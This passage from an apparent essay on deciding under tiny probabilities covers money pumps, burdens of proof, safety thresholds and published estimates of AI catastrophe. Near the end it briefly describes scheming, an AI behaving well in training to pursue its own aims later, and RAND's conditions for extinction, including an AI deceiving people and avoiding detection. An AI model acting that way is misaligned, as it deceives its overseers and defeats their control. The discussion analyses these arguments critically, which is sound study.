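Another way to test a decision rule is to see whether somebody could exploit a person who follows it. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the general method, which is to show that such a person would end up paying for something they could have kept for free. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit they prefer. After three swaps, they will have the fruit they started with and three cents less.

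A person who ignores small probabilities one at a time can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose their limit is one in a million, and a swindler offers them a cent to accept a ticket in a draw with two million numbers. If their number comes up, they lose $1 million. The risk is below their limit, so they take the cent. If they keep judging each ticket separately, they will accept a million tickets and collect $10,000. They now have a 50% chance of losing $1 million, so they gladly pay the swindler $100,000 to take the tickets back. This leaves them with $90,000 less than they started with.

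They could avoid this by judging all their tickets together, which would lead them to stop after the first. But then they must keep track of every small risk they have taken or might take later, which is Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma again. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

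Fanatics are also vulnerable to money pumps, which Kosonen lists among the objections to their view. The St Petersburg game shows how one might work. A player who values the game by its infinite expectation will exchange one unplayed ticket for another, since the two are equally good. But any payout from the second ticket, even a billion ducats, is finite, so the player will value it less than the unplayed first ticket and pay to swap back. The player ends up with the original ticket and less money, despite knowing in advance that this would happen.

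So money pumps do not settle the dispute. They are perhaps more troubling for people who ignore small risks, because a swindler could sell a million tickets but nobody could fund a St Petersburg game.

### The costs of every option

Beckstead and Thomas show why nobody has found a comfortable position. They imagine a person with one year left to live. The devil offers to swap that year for a 99.9% chance of ten years. If the person accepts, he offers to swap that for a chance of about 99.8% of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the possible years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die that night.

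Most people would want to stop early. After ten trades, for example, the person has a 99% chance of ten billion years. But they then have to explain what was wrong with the eleventh trade. There are three ways to respond:

| Response | What it commits a person to |
|---|---|
| Refuse one of the trades ("timid") | Sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability |
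| Take them all ("reckless") | Giving up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough one |
| Say that each trade is an improvement but the last deal is worse than the first ("non-transitive") | A series of improvements can make things worse |

Wilkinson uses the same sequence to argue for taking every trade, though he admits that people may find refusing one less strange than fanaticism. He defends only fanaticism, which is a weaker claim than that people should always maximise expected value. He also warns against relying on intuitions about small probabilities, because they are often wrong. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. His warning is fair, but it also weakens the intuition that each of the devil's trades is a good one.

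Kosonen presents an argument that relies less on intuitions about tiny numbers. Suppose a safe choice certainly creates one happy life, while a risky one has a 28% chance of creating four and otherwise creates none. Far away is a planet that nobody can affect. It has no happy lives in the case where the risky choice would succeed, and otherwise has one, two or three, with a 24% chance of each. The totals for the two places together are:

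| Happy lives in total | With the safe choice | With the risky choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 28% |

The risky choice is clearly better overall, because it moves 4% of the probability from one life to four. If the distant planet should make no difference to a decision on Earth, the risky choice must also be better without it. With a million possible outcomes instead of four, the same reasoning supports a gamble with a chance just above one in a million of creating a million lives, and it doesn't depend on assuming that expected value is the right guide.

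The argument is ingenious but not conclusive. Kosonen points out that its two principles contradict each other once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, as in the St Petersburg game. One of them therefore has to be restricted, and readers may doubt that it was as obvious as it first seemed.

Timid views such as tail discounting have other odd results. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance of creating one if the first probability is just below the limit and the second is just above it. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for *bad* outcomes, which matter more for catastrophes. To get below the limit, someone who discounts small risks would replace a small chance of one death with a very slightly smaller chance of any number of deaths.

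Reckless views lead to problems when payoffs can be infinite. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a long enough life to the certainty of a shorter one must also prefer any chance of living forever to the certainty of a finite life. They would accept the finite life only if eternal life were proven impossible.

These puzzles arise only when the stakes can grow without limit, which is not the case in most decisions about risk. Eight billion deaths is a finite loss, and many timid people would still count a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Including future generations would raise the stakes enormously and perhaps bring back some of the puzzles, but the conclusion that $80 million would be well spent doesn't depend on including them.

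### One in a million in practice

Lewis thinks people invoke Pascal's mugging far too readily. He has heard people say that working on a risk they put at one in 1,000 would mean falling for Pascal's wager. In his view, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ might justify that worry, but one in a million does not, because people routinely act on risks of that size and consider doing so ordinary prudence.

Besides pilots and asteroid hunters, Lewis mentions voters. In an election with ten million voters, one vote might have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. If the better party would bring each of 20 million residents a benefit worth $1,000, the expected benefit of the vote is $2,000, which is a good return on half an hour spent voting. Building inspectors are another example. Lewis estimates that about one building in a million, or fewer, collapses each year, and any one inspection lowers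 that risk only slightly, but people still expect inspectors to be thorough.

The fact that people habitually ignore small risks doesn't show that doing so is rational. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, so people also ignore risks that are far too large to ignore. Lewis concedes that society may spend too much on airline safety or asteroids. But he argues that this would be because the costs exceed the benefits, and that anyone who wants to show this has to calculate both.

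Safety standards contain many explicit limits:

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Highway bridges in the United States | About one failure in 4,300 over a 75-year life |
| Industrial air pollution in the United States | A lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 for the people most exposed, and one in a million for as many others as possible |
| Licensed American rocket launches | A one-in-a-million chance of injury or death per launch for any member of the public |
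| Large airliners | One in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure |

The limits differ partly because they cover different periods. A bridge's lifetime is more than 600,000 times as long as an hour of flight, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Most of these limits are for deciding whether engineers may accept a risk they have studied, rather than whether they may ignore it. The British safety regulator treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable, but still expects companies to reduce it further where that is reasonably easy. The American rules for rockets address the grouping problem by limiting the total risk to everybody as well as the risk to each person. The total limit is one expected casualty in 10,000 launches, so a company can't make a launch acceptable by spreading the danger over more people.

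Rules for dams also tie the acceptable probability of failure to the number of deaths it would cause. The American Bureau of Reclamation uses a guideline of one expected death per thousand years. This allows a dam that would kill one person a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, but a dam that would kill 1,000 people only a one-in-a-million chance. (Separate limits on failure apply whatever the number of deaths.) Huw Price's title *Big Bang, Low Bar* expresses a similar idea, that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which a warning should be taken seriously.

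If someone extended the dam engineers' guideline to an event that would kill all eight billion people, which the engineers never meant it to cover, the limit would be about one in eight trillion per year. A risk of one in a billion per year would be 8,000 times too high. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that a risk meets that limit would take about 24 trillion years without a catastrophe.

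## Who has to prove what

Nobody can supply 24 trillion years of experience, so people who disagree about a catastrophe often argue over who has to prove their case. One side wants proof that a machine is dangerous, while the other wants proof that it is safe. They may be talking about different burdens. The evidential burden is what someone has to show before others should believe a claim, and the practical burden is what they have to show before others should allow an action.

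### Evidence in odds and bits

Bayes' rule shows how large an evidential burden is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To lower an estimate of an event's chance from even odds to one in a million, someone needs evidence that is about a million times more likely if the event won't happen than if it will.

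People also measure evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Moving from even odds to one in a million takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. For the suspicious coin discussed earlier, each head is one bit of evidence that it has two heads, because a two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads. Twenty bits is therefore 20 heads in a row.

| Confidence in the claim | Odds | Bits needed from even odds |
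|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | 20 |

The table is the same whether the claim is that a disaster will happen or that it won't.

The burden of proof grows steadily as claimed confidence rises, with no sudden jump at 99% or anywhere else. In *AGB's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, AGB questioned the advice to hesitate before going above 99%, and suspected that it came from the habit of counting in hundredths. People who counted in millionths might not hesitate until 999,999 in a million. The table supports this suspicion, because going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much evidence as going from 90% to 99%.

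Twenty bits of evidence can also be easy to get. In the original British lottery, any given set of six numbers had about one chance in 14 million of being drawn. Someone who sees those numbers in the next day's newspaper can be at least 99% sure that they came up, so one line of print has supplied about 30 bits. The line is such strong evidence because a newspaper would almost never print exactly those numbers if the draw had produced others. Evidence this strong is harder to get for untestable events because nobody can publish the result beforehand.

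People have to rely on arguments instead, and an argument is weak evidence when someone could easily have produced it even if its conclusion were false. Suppose a safety review would approve 99% of safe machines and 1% of dangerous ones. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 99, or 6.6 bits, however small the probability it reports. This restates in bits the point Ord and colleagues made about flawed arguments. If the reviewers would have approved the machine whatever they found, the ratio is 1 and their approval is no evidence that the machine is safe.

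### "We cannot know"

Some people reply that nobody can have evidence about an event without precedent. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this case about AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to, and he thinks nobody can predict the longer-term effects of any technology that radical. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He also thinks long discussion makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a changed society would hold together.

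The writer Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it'll be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a good reason to relax.

Cowen expects a great deal of disruption, and he supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it, so "It'll be fine" doesn't quite describe his conclusion. He replied to Alexander, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, their exchange was partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood him. Cowen's main reason for going ahead is that the calm of recent decades will end anyway, so people should at least get the benefits of AI in exchange. This argument concerns the practical burden and doesn't require the risk to be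 small. But he also called extinction a distant possibility, and complete ignorance supports neither that claim nor a prediction of doom.

Being unable to predict the distant future doesn't mean we can't predict anything nearer. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* pointed out that engineers can tell in advance that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

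Alexander thinks complete uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%, as with the meaningless question of whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". This rule leads to a contradiction. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, applies it to an unknown colour. Red, black and blue each get a probability of one half, which makes one and a half in total, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than one.

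One could instead divide the probability equally among all the colours, but then the answer depends on how many colours there are. *On Having No Clue* argues that people can only defend a particular way of dividing up the possibilities by assuming that the parts are equally likely, which is what they wanted to show. Cowen's many distant futures have this problem too. Alexander points out that listing 100 possible outcomes for the starship, one of which is that everyone dies, doesn't show that the chance of everyone dying is 1%.

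The choice of starting probability can matter more than the evidence. Suppose three people agree on evidence for a disaster with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, or about 10 bits:

| Starting probability | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91% |
| One in a million | 0.1% |

None of the three has made a mistake in using the evidence. They can settle their disagreement only by defending their starting probabilities or finding much more evidence. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* calls such estimates "non-canonical". *Should you go with your best guess* goes further, arguing that when the available information doesn't determine a single number, a rational person doesn't need to have one. Such a person might start with a range of 1% to 50% and end with a range of 91% to 99.9%. That seems more honest than picking an arbitrary number, though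 it can leave the person without clear advice on what to do.

### The reply from base rates

Cowen's defenders have a better reply than an appeal to ignorance. They can argue that humanity has never gone extinct, so anyone who predicts extinction should start from a low probability and raise it only on strong evidence. Good forecasters usually work this way. According to *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, most competitive forecasters start with how often similar things have happened, because stories about the future tend to be too specific to be probable.

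Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction was constant, then by the rule of three it was probably below one in 1,000 per century. Someone who starts from that figure and claims that extinction this century is more likely than not must produce about 10 bits of evidence. Alexander's objection to Cowen doesn't remove that burden.

But the record only covers dangers that were present for most of that time, such as asteroids. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than one of the 3,000 centuries. IEET's *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes* adds the problem, discussed earlier, that only survivors can examine such a record. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They suggest that analysts systematically invent and refine scenarios of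 catastrophe, because many of the risks of advanced AI are ones nobody has thought of.

Some people have used history to get much smaller numbers. *Can a conflict cause human extinction* used data on wars from 1400 to 2000. It followed an earlier analysis by the same writer, who fitted 111 types of curve to the death tolls of wars between 1816 and 2014 and estimated an astronomically low yearly chance that a war would kill everyone. No war in either period came close to killing everybody, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far beyond the data, as Goldman Sachs's calculation did. It also relies on the assumption that a future war with new kinds of weapon would follow the same curve.

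Alexander answers arguments from base rates by saying that people can always choose a different one. If AI belongs with the hundred or so major inventions since farming began, none of which killed everyone, the base rate for catastrophe looks like zero. If it belongs with the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species followed an earlier one, the base rate looks like 100%, because on his account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time. People on the forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

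His second class is weaker, because *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of Africa for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody knows why *Homo habilis* died out. But neither class could justify near-certainty, even if both descriptions were right. By the rule of three, a hundred harmless inventions give an upper bound of 3% on the chance that the next one is harmful. Twelve extinctions out of twelve give a 93% chance of a thirteenth, by the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for a company's record. Also, no earlier invention could make its own plans, and no earlier species was designed by the one before it. Anyone who relies on either class has to argue that this difference doesn't matter.

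Finally, Alexander considers whether Cowen means that a claim without proof gets a probability of zero. He compares this to the early days of COVID-19, when, by his account, doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people because nobody had studied the question. If nobody has looked, a lack of findings is equally likely whether or not the virus spreads, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should not change.

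### Which claim is extraordinary

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell have had a more careful version of this argument. They disagree about longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to their effects on the far future. Many longtermists want to prevent human extinction because so many people could live later. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction tends to weaken the case for preventing it.

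In a simple model where the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity survives four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk raises the average to five. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. The gain is huge only if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, which longtermists call the time of perils hypothesis. For example, if every later century has a risk of one in a million, removing a 20% risk this century adds 200,000 centuries on average.

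Thorstad thought the hypothesis was probably false and the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell replied in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that this isn't enough to make the stakes low. On the figures above, a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true is worth 2,000 centuries, far more than the single century at stake if it is false. A critic would have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, or that equally large stakes on the other side cancel out the stakes if it is true.

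In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) objected to giving a strong claim a probability such as 1% without new evidence and then relying on the size of the stakes. Anyone can do this for any claim. Thorstad's example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the far future exclude one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities.

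The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce enormous values are detailed claims too. They require that risk is high now, falls rapidly within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then stays low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that longtermists use the gambit repeatedly, first for uncertain facts and then for uncertain moral theories. Eight successive steps at 1% each give 10⁻¹⁶, a probability low enough that Bradley Monton would ignore it.

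Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was only an illustration and his subject was how expected value works. He also thinks, with good reason, that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils, because people want to survive and will work to lower the risk, while hardly anyone will work for universal carols.

An exchange below Chappell's essay shows that a different question can change who seems to be making the extraordinary claim. One reader compared someone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance with someone who gives it 10⁻²⁰. The second person sounds wildly overconfident. But if both are asked how likely humanity is to die out in some much later century, given that it has survived until then, the second can say one in 1,000, while the first has to give a tiny number and now sounds overconfident.

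The reader later withdrew the objection. If humanity has survived *N* centuries, a risk of about 1 in *N* for the next one is quite a modest estimate, and if the risk keeps falling like that, the average length of the future is infinite. This defense is weaker than it sounds, though. If the risk in century *N* is 1 in *N* + 1, the average grows without limit, but so slowly that the first million centuries add only about 13 centuries to it. For the stakes to be enormous, the population must also keep growing, or the risk must fall faster, and then a longtermist needs to explain why it would.

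Thorstad treats lasting safety as the extraordinary claim, while Chappell treats near-certainty that it won't happen as the extraordinary one. The gap between 1% and 10⁻¹⁵ is about 43 bits of evidence, and neither cites evidence nearly that strong, so nearly all of the gap comes from their starting points. Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't mean "safe to ignore", and Thorstad is right that even 1% needs justification. The more a longtermist's conclusion depends on a billion years without an exception, the more justification it needs.

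### Unequal costs of error

Their dispute is about what to believe, while Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is concerned with the practical burden of proof. He supports his principle, that warnings of worse disasters deserve a lower bar, mainly with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Hospitals accept many false alarms so that they don't miss a heart attack. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that they don't convict the innocent. Both could make errors at the same rate, but they try to avoid opposite errors because the more harmful error is different in each case.

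The burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, a doctor should order the test whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. How bad the mistakes are doesn't change the probability itself, so a juror who votes to acquit at 80% still thinks the defendant is probably guilty.

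Price applies this to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed such warnings as fearmongering. Leading scientists were among those giving the warnings, and he doubts that the editors had enough expertise to dismiss them with the certainty required. He suggests, very roughly, that an acceptable risk would be about one in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights. Starting from even odds, it takes about 23 bits of evidence to show that a risk is that low.

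A doctoral student who models AI risk, commenting on the newsletter of AI industry critic Gary Marcus, suggests that analysts first settle the risk threshold for a particular decision, because a probability of doom matters only for the decisions it might change. If a policy makes sense at any risk above 0.1%, two people who put the risk at 2% and 40% can agree to adopt it without settling their disagreement.

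### Three objections to the low bar

Price considers two objections to his argument. The first is that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had objective probabilities, while nobody has them for AI. He replies that the difference is only one of degree. The engineers had no large trials either, and people often have to decide using rough and disputed numbers because doing nothing is also a choice.

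The difference of degree is large, however. The engineers could examine seals that had eroded on earlier flights. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't spend much time on alien invasions. Price's reply shows that officials have to choose, but not that a particular disputed number should guide their choice.

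The second objection Price considers is Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could stop any project by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. Price answers that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But claiming a probability takes no effort, which was Thorstad's complaint, and experts are often overconfident. The low bar therefore can't replace the evidential burden, and someone who raises an alarm has to offer a little evidence before anyone else has to answer.

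A third objection is that precautions also do harm. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* asks how much individual liberty people should give up to reduce existential risk, and argues that the subject distracts from harms they can already see. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the earlier name of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, complained that the costs of restricting or stopping AI may be enormous but that nobody seems to count them. Precautions can also kill people. Japanese officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the stress and disruption of the evacuations after Fukushima.

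This changes the break-even calculation. Suppose a technology would save 100,000 lives a year but might kill all eight billion people, and a year's delay would remove the danger. Delay would then save more lives than it loses, on average, only if the chance of disaster is above one in 80,000. At one in a million, the delay would lose 100,000 lives to save an average of 8,000. If the technology would also protect people against some other catastrophe, as Cowen expects of AI, then both delaying and proceeding risk a "big bang", and the principle by itself favours neither.

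Price mentions the people whom safety measures would harm, but only as people who may have a motive for attacking the messenger. They may have one, but they would also bear the burden of those measures. His principle works best for steps that take little money or effort, such as listening to a warning, paying for research or checking a seal. These steps need less evidence to justify them because little is lost if the alarm is false. Banning a useful technology sacrifices far more, so supporters of a ban need a correspondingly stronger case.

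### What courts can do

Judges sometimes have to decide whether an activity may go ahead before scientists have settled how dangerous it is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, gives American examples. In 1946 an appeal court declared, in a case about coal mining that might make a railway line subside, that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". In 1997 a judge in Hawaii compared calculated costs and probabilities and refused to stop the launch of the *Cassini* spacecraft. The first approach would forbid almost everything if judges applied it literally, and the second depends on numbers that may be wrong.

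Johnson argues that probability estimates are particularly unreliable for experiments like the collider at CERN. Nearly everyone who understood the machine well enough to assess it had ties to it, and all five members of the 2008 safety group worked in CERN's theory division. The assessment also relied on physics that the collider was meant to investigate, such as whether small black holes evaporate. The error term discussed earlier would also exceed any very small estimate.

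Johnson also describes how the wording changed as the results were passed on. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group, relying on their work, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then called the group's report "proof" of safety. One senior official said that staff were told to describe the probability as zero instead of very small. Physicists also joked that, under quantum mechanics, the collider has a minute chance of producing dragons. Johnson points out that the same is true of almost anything, and that no critic had based an objection on it.

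He proposes that judges examine the people and the argument instead of trying to decide the physics. They would ask who carried out the assessment, whether the assessors' careers depended on its result, and whether their organisation tolerated disagreement. They would also ask how complicated the argument is. Even a biased person won't conclude that 2 + 2 = 5, but a long chain of reasoning contains many choices of data and assumptions, and bias can affect each of them.

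Judges could also compare what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. In one book, the physicist Lisa Randall wrote that the chance of dangerous black holes was small enough to ignore. She also blamed the financial crisis on experts who had ignored unlikely events, and warned that experts have conflicts of interest. She admitted that she didn't quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts.

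These tests help a judge decide how much an expert's assurance is worth. If the assessors would have reached the same verdict whether or not the machine was safe, their assurance is worth nothing, and the judge is left with the starting probability. As Johnson accepts, this isn't evidence that the machine is dangerous, and a judge who stopped every experiment assessed by insiders would stop many safe ones. The critics may have motives too, so they deserve the same scrutiny. Randall could also answer that her two opinions differ because physicists had a check that bankers lacked, namely the survival of stars through billions of years of similar collisions.

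### What a near-certain claim owes

We can reasonably ask for four things from anyone who claims to be nearly certain, in either direction, about an untestable event. How much of each they should provide depends on the odds they claim.

People who argue from a probability estimate should state their assumptions, including their starting probability and the reference class behind it. Critics can then attack the weakest one. For example, a physicist who relies on cosmic rays should state how many heavy nuclei the rays are assumed to contain, and someone who predicts disaster should list the steps that all have to happen.

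They should also have a second argument that doesn't fail when the first one does. As with the collider, two arguments worth 10 bits each add up to 20 only if their errors are independent. Otherwise the second may add only a bit or two.

People can also check some predictions before the event itself. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that forecasts stated as probabilities let everyone see who is consistently right. A correct prediction supports a view only to the extent that rival views made it less likely. If one side gave a result a 90% chance and the other gave it 45%, the result is one bit of evidence for the first side. It would take 20 independent successes like that to move the second side's view from even odds to about one in a million.

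Finally, they should describe what would change their minds. Someone who puts a risk at one in a million should be able to name a finding that would raise their estimate to one in 1,000, and someone who is sure of disaster should be able to name one that would lower theirs by as much. If an accident would be evidence of danger, a year without one must be at least slight evidence of safety, so a person who would take both as signs of danger can't count either as evidence.

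## Claims of near-certain safety and near-certain doom from AI

People who argue about whether AI will destroy humanity have published probabilities from less than one in 10,000 to more than 99.9999%. Most of the figures are far from either end, and they don't all describe the same event.

### Who claims what

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that warnings about AI's threat to humanity were "complete B.S." Lists of people's estimates of the probability of doom from AI usually show his as below 0.01%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the probability at 99.999999% in 2024. He thinks nobody could keep control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task.

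In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone. A reader could give this claim a 98% chance of being true, think there is only a 50% chance that anyone will build such a system, and so put the overall probability of this disaster at 49%. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop people from building it, so they don't regard disaster as inevitable. Lists of such estimates usually put Yudkowsky's overall probability above 95%.

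Surveys give much lower numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI specialists estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a slightly different question in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, are among those who have given estimates in interviews.

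| Who | Year | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | as usually listed | AI wipes out humanity | below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists (median) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | Extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| Hinton | 2024 | Extinction from AI within 30 years | 10% to 20% |
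| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Yudkowsky | as usually listed | AI catastrophe | above 95% |
| Yampolskiy | 2024 | AI catastrophe | 99.999999% |

These answers are rough. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers only about disasters caused by people losing control of AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI disasters of any kind, although one kind of disaster can't be more likely than all kinds combined.

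Even so, the estimates in the table make it hard to defend comparing AI catastrophe with a collision between identifiers. A probability of 0.01% is about 5 × 10³² times the chance that two given identifiers match, and it implies an expected toll of 800,000 deaths. Anyone making the comparison first has to show that the probability is far below nearly every published estimate, including the one attributed to LeCun.

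Yampolskiy has just as much to show. His odds differ from LeCun's by a factor of about a trillion, or 40 bits of evidence.

### One in a million

In 2015 an online calculator let people estimate the value of work on AI risk. It offered options from 90% down to 0.01% for the chance that dangerous superintelligence would appear within a century. Some users complained that they couldn't choose one in a million or one in a billion.

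Scott Alexander replied that hardly anyone could know the future of technology that well. He asked them to imagine writing down a million predictions like "there will not be superintelligent AI this century". At 25 to a page, these would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. Someone whose one-in-a-million estimates were justified would make about one mistake in all 27. (By the same measure, Yampolskiy would need nearly 2,700 volumes.)

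Besides the experiments on overconfidence described earlier, Alexander had two reasons for doubt. One was the record of people who said that a technology would never arrive or was far away. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and he flew in 1903. Like any list of famous failures, that record leaves out the people who were right, such as those who said perpetual motion machines would never work.

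His other reason was that anyone who gives a tiny estimate rules out possibilities they may never have considered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that most of the difficulty in making a mind lies in getting as far as a rat's brain, and a 10% chance that researchers get that far this century. This route alone gives human-level AI a 1% chance. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million must be extremely confident that this route and every other one will fail.

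Some of the users denied that anyone would build human-level AI by 2115. Few people would say that now. The researchers in Grace's survey estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047.

Alexander accepted that some one-in-a-million claims are easy to justify. Anyone can say that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because the number of tickets is known. He compared this to throwing darts at a target that is almost entirely red with a speck of blue, where even a bad player can be confident of missing the speck. He therefore objects to tiny probabilities that nobody has derived from a model. His objection doesn't prove that the risk from AI is at least 1%.

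The best case for a very low estimate of extinction risk probably begins with how hard it would be to kill everyone. People live on every continent, in remote places and under many governments. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, considered several ways AI might cause human extinction. They concluded that an AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, deceive people, avoid detection, and keep running once nobody was left to maintain it. They thought this would be immensely difficult but could not rule it out.

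LeCun adds that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. An optimist can also point out that people would see smaller disasters first and respond to them.

These are good reasons to think extinction is much less likely than other AI disasters, and perhaps to put its probability well below 1%. They don't easily justify a figure as low as one in a million. If catastrophe requires five conditions, each would need a probability of only about 6%, given the ones before it, for the total to be that low. The RAND study also isn't evidence against outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which the 2023 survey counted too.

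The dart comparison works only if people agree on which outcome is the tiny part of the target. LeCun thinks it is catastrophe, because so much would have to go wrong, while people who expect doom often think it is survival.

### The counting argument

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument for near-certain doom. If there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and people could survive only a few of them. For instance, a system whose goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would have a use for all the land and energy that people depend on. If a million goals were equally likely and only one were safe, the chance of survival would be one in a million.

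The difficulty is the phrase "without a strong reason". In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument to creationist arguments about the origin of proteins. As with Hoyle's enzymes, a tiny fraction implies a tiny probability only if something like a random draw takes place.

One version of the argument, from a report by Joe Carlsmith, concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. The argument goes that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while an honest system needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" schemers and training should be expected to produce one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that training an AI is nothing like a random draw.

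Belrose and Pope test this reasoning on a case with a known answer. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, so the number of ways to get all 992 right and give any answer at all to the rest has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways give nonsense on new sums. If the counting argument were right, the network should have memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition, yet networks trained like this do learn to add. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that do perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, so the bad solutions exist, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

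According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to treat possibilities as equally likely because we know of no reason to favour one. This works for dice and random identifiers because people design them to make each outcome equally likely, but nobody designed AI training to choose goals evenly.

If training makes the one safe goal ten million times as likely as each of the 999,999 others, the chance of getting the safe goal is 91%. If training makes it only a thousand times as likely, the chance is 0.1%. The number of goals is the same in both cases, so nobody can work out the chance of a safe goal without also knowing how strongly training favours some goals over others.

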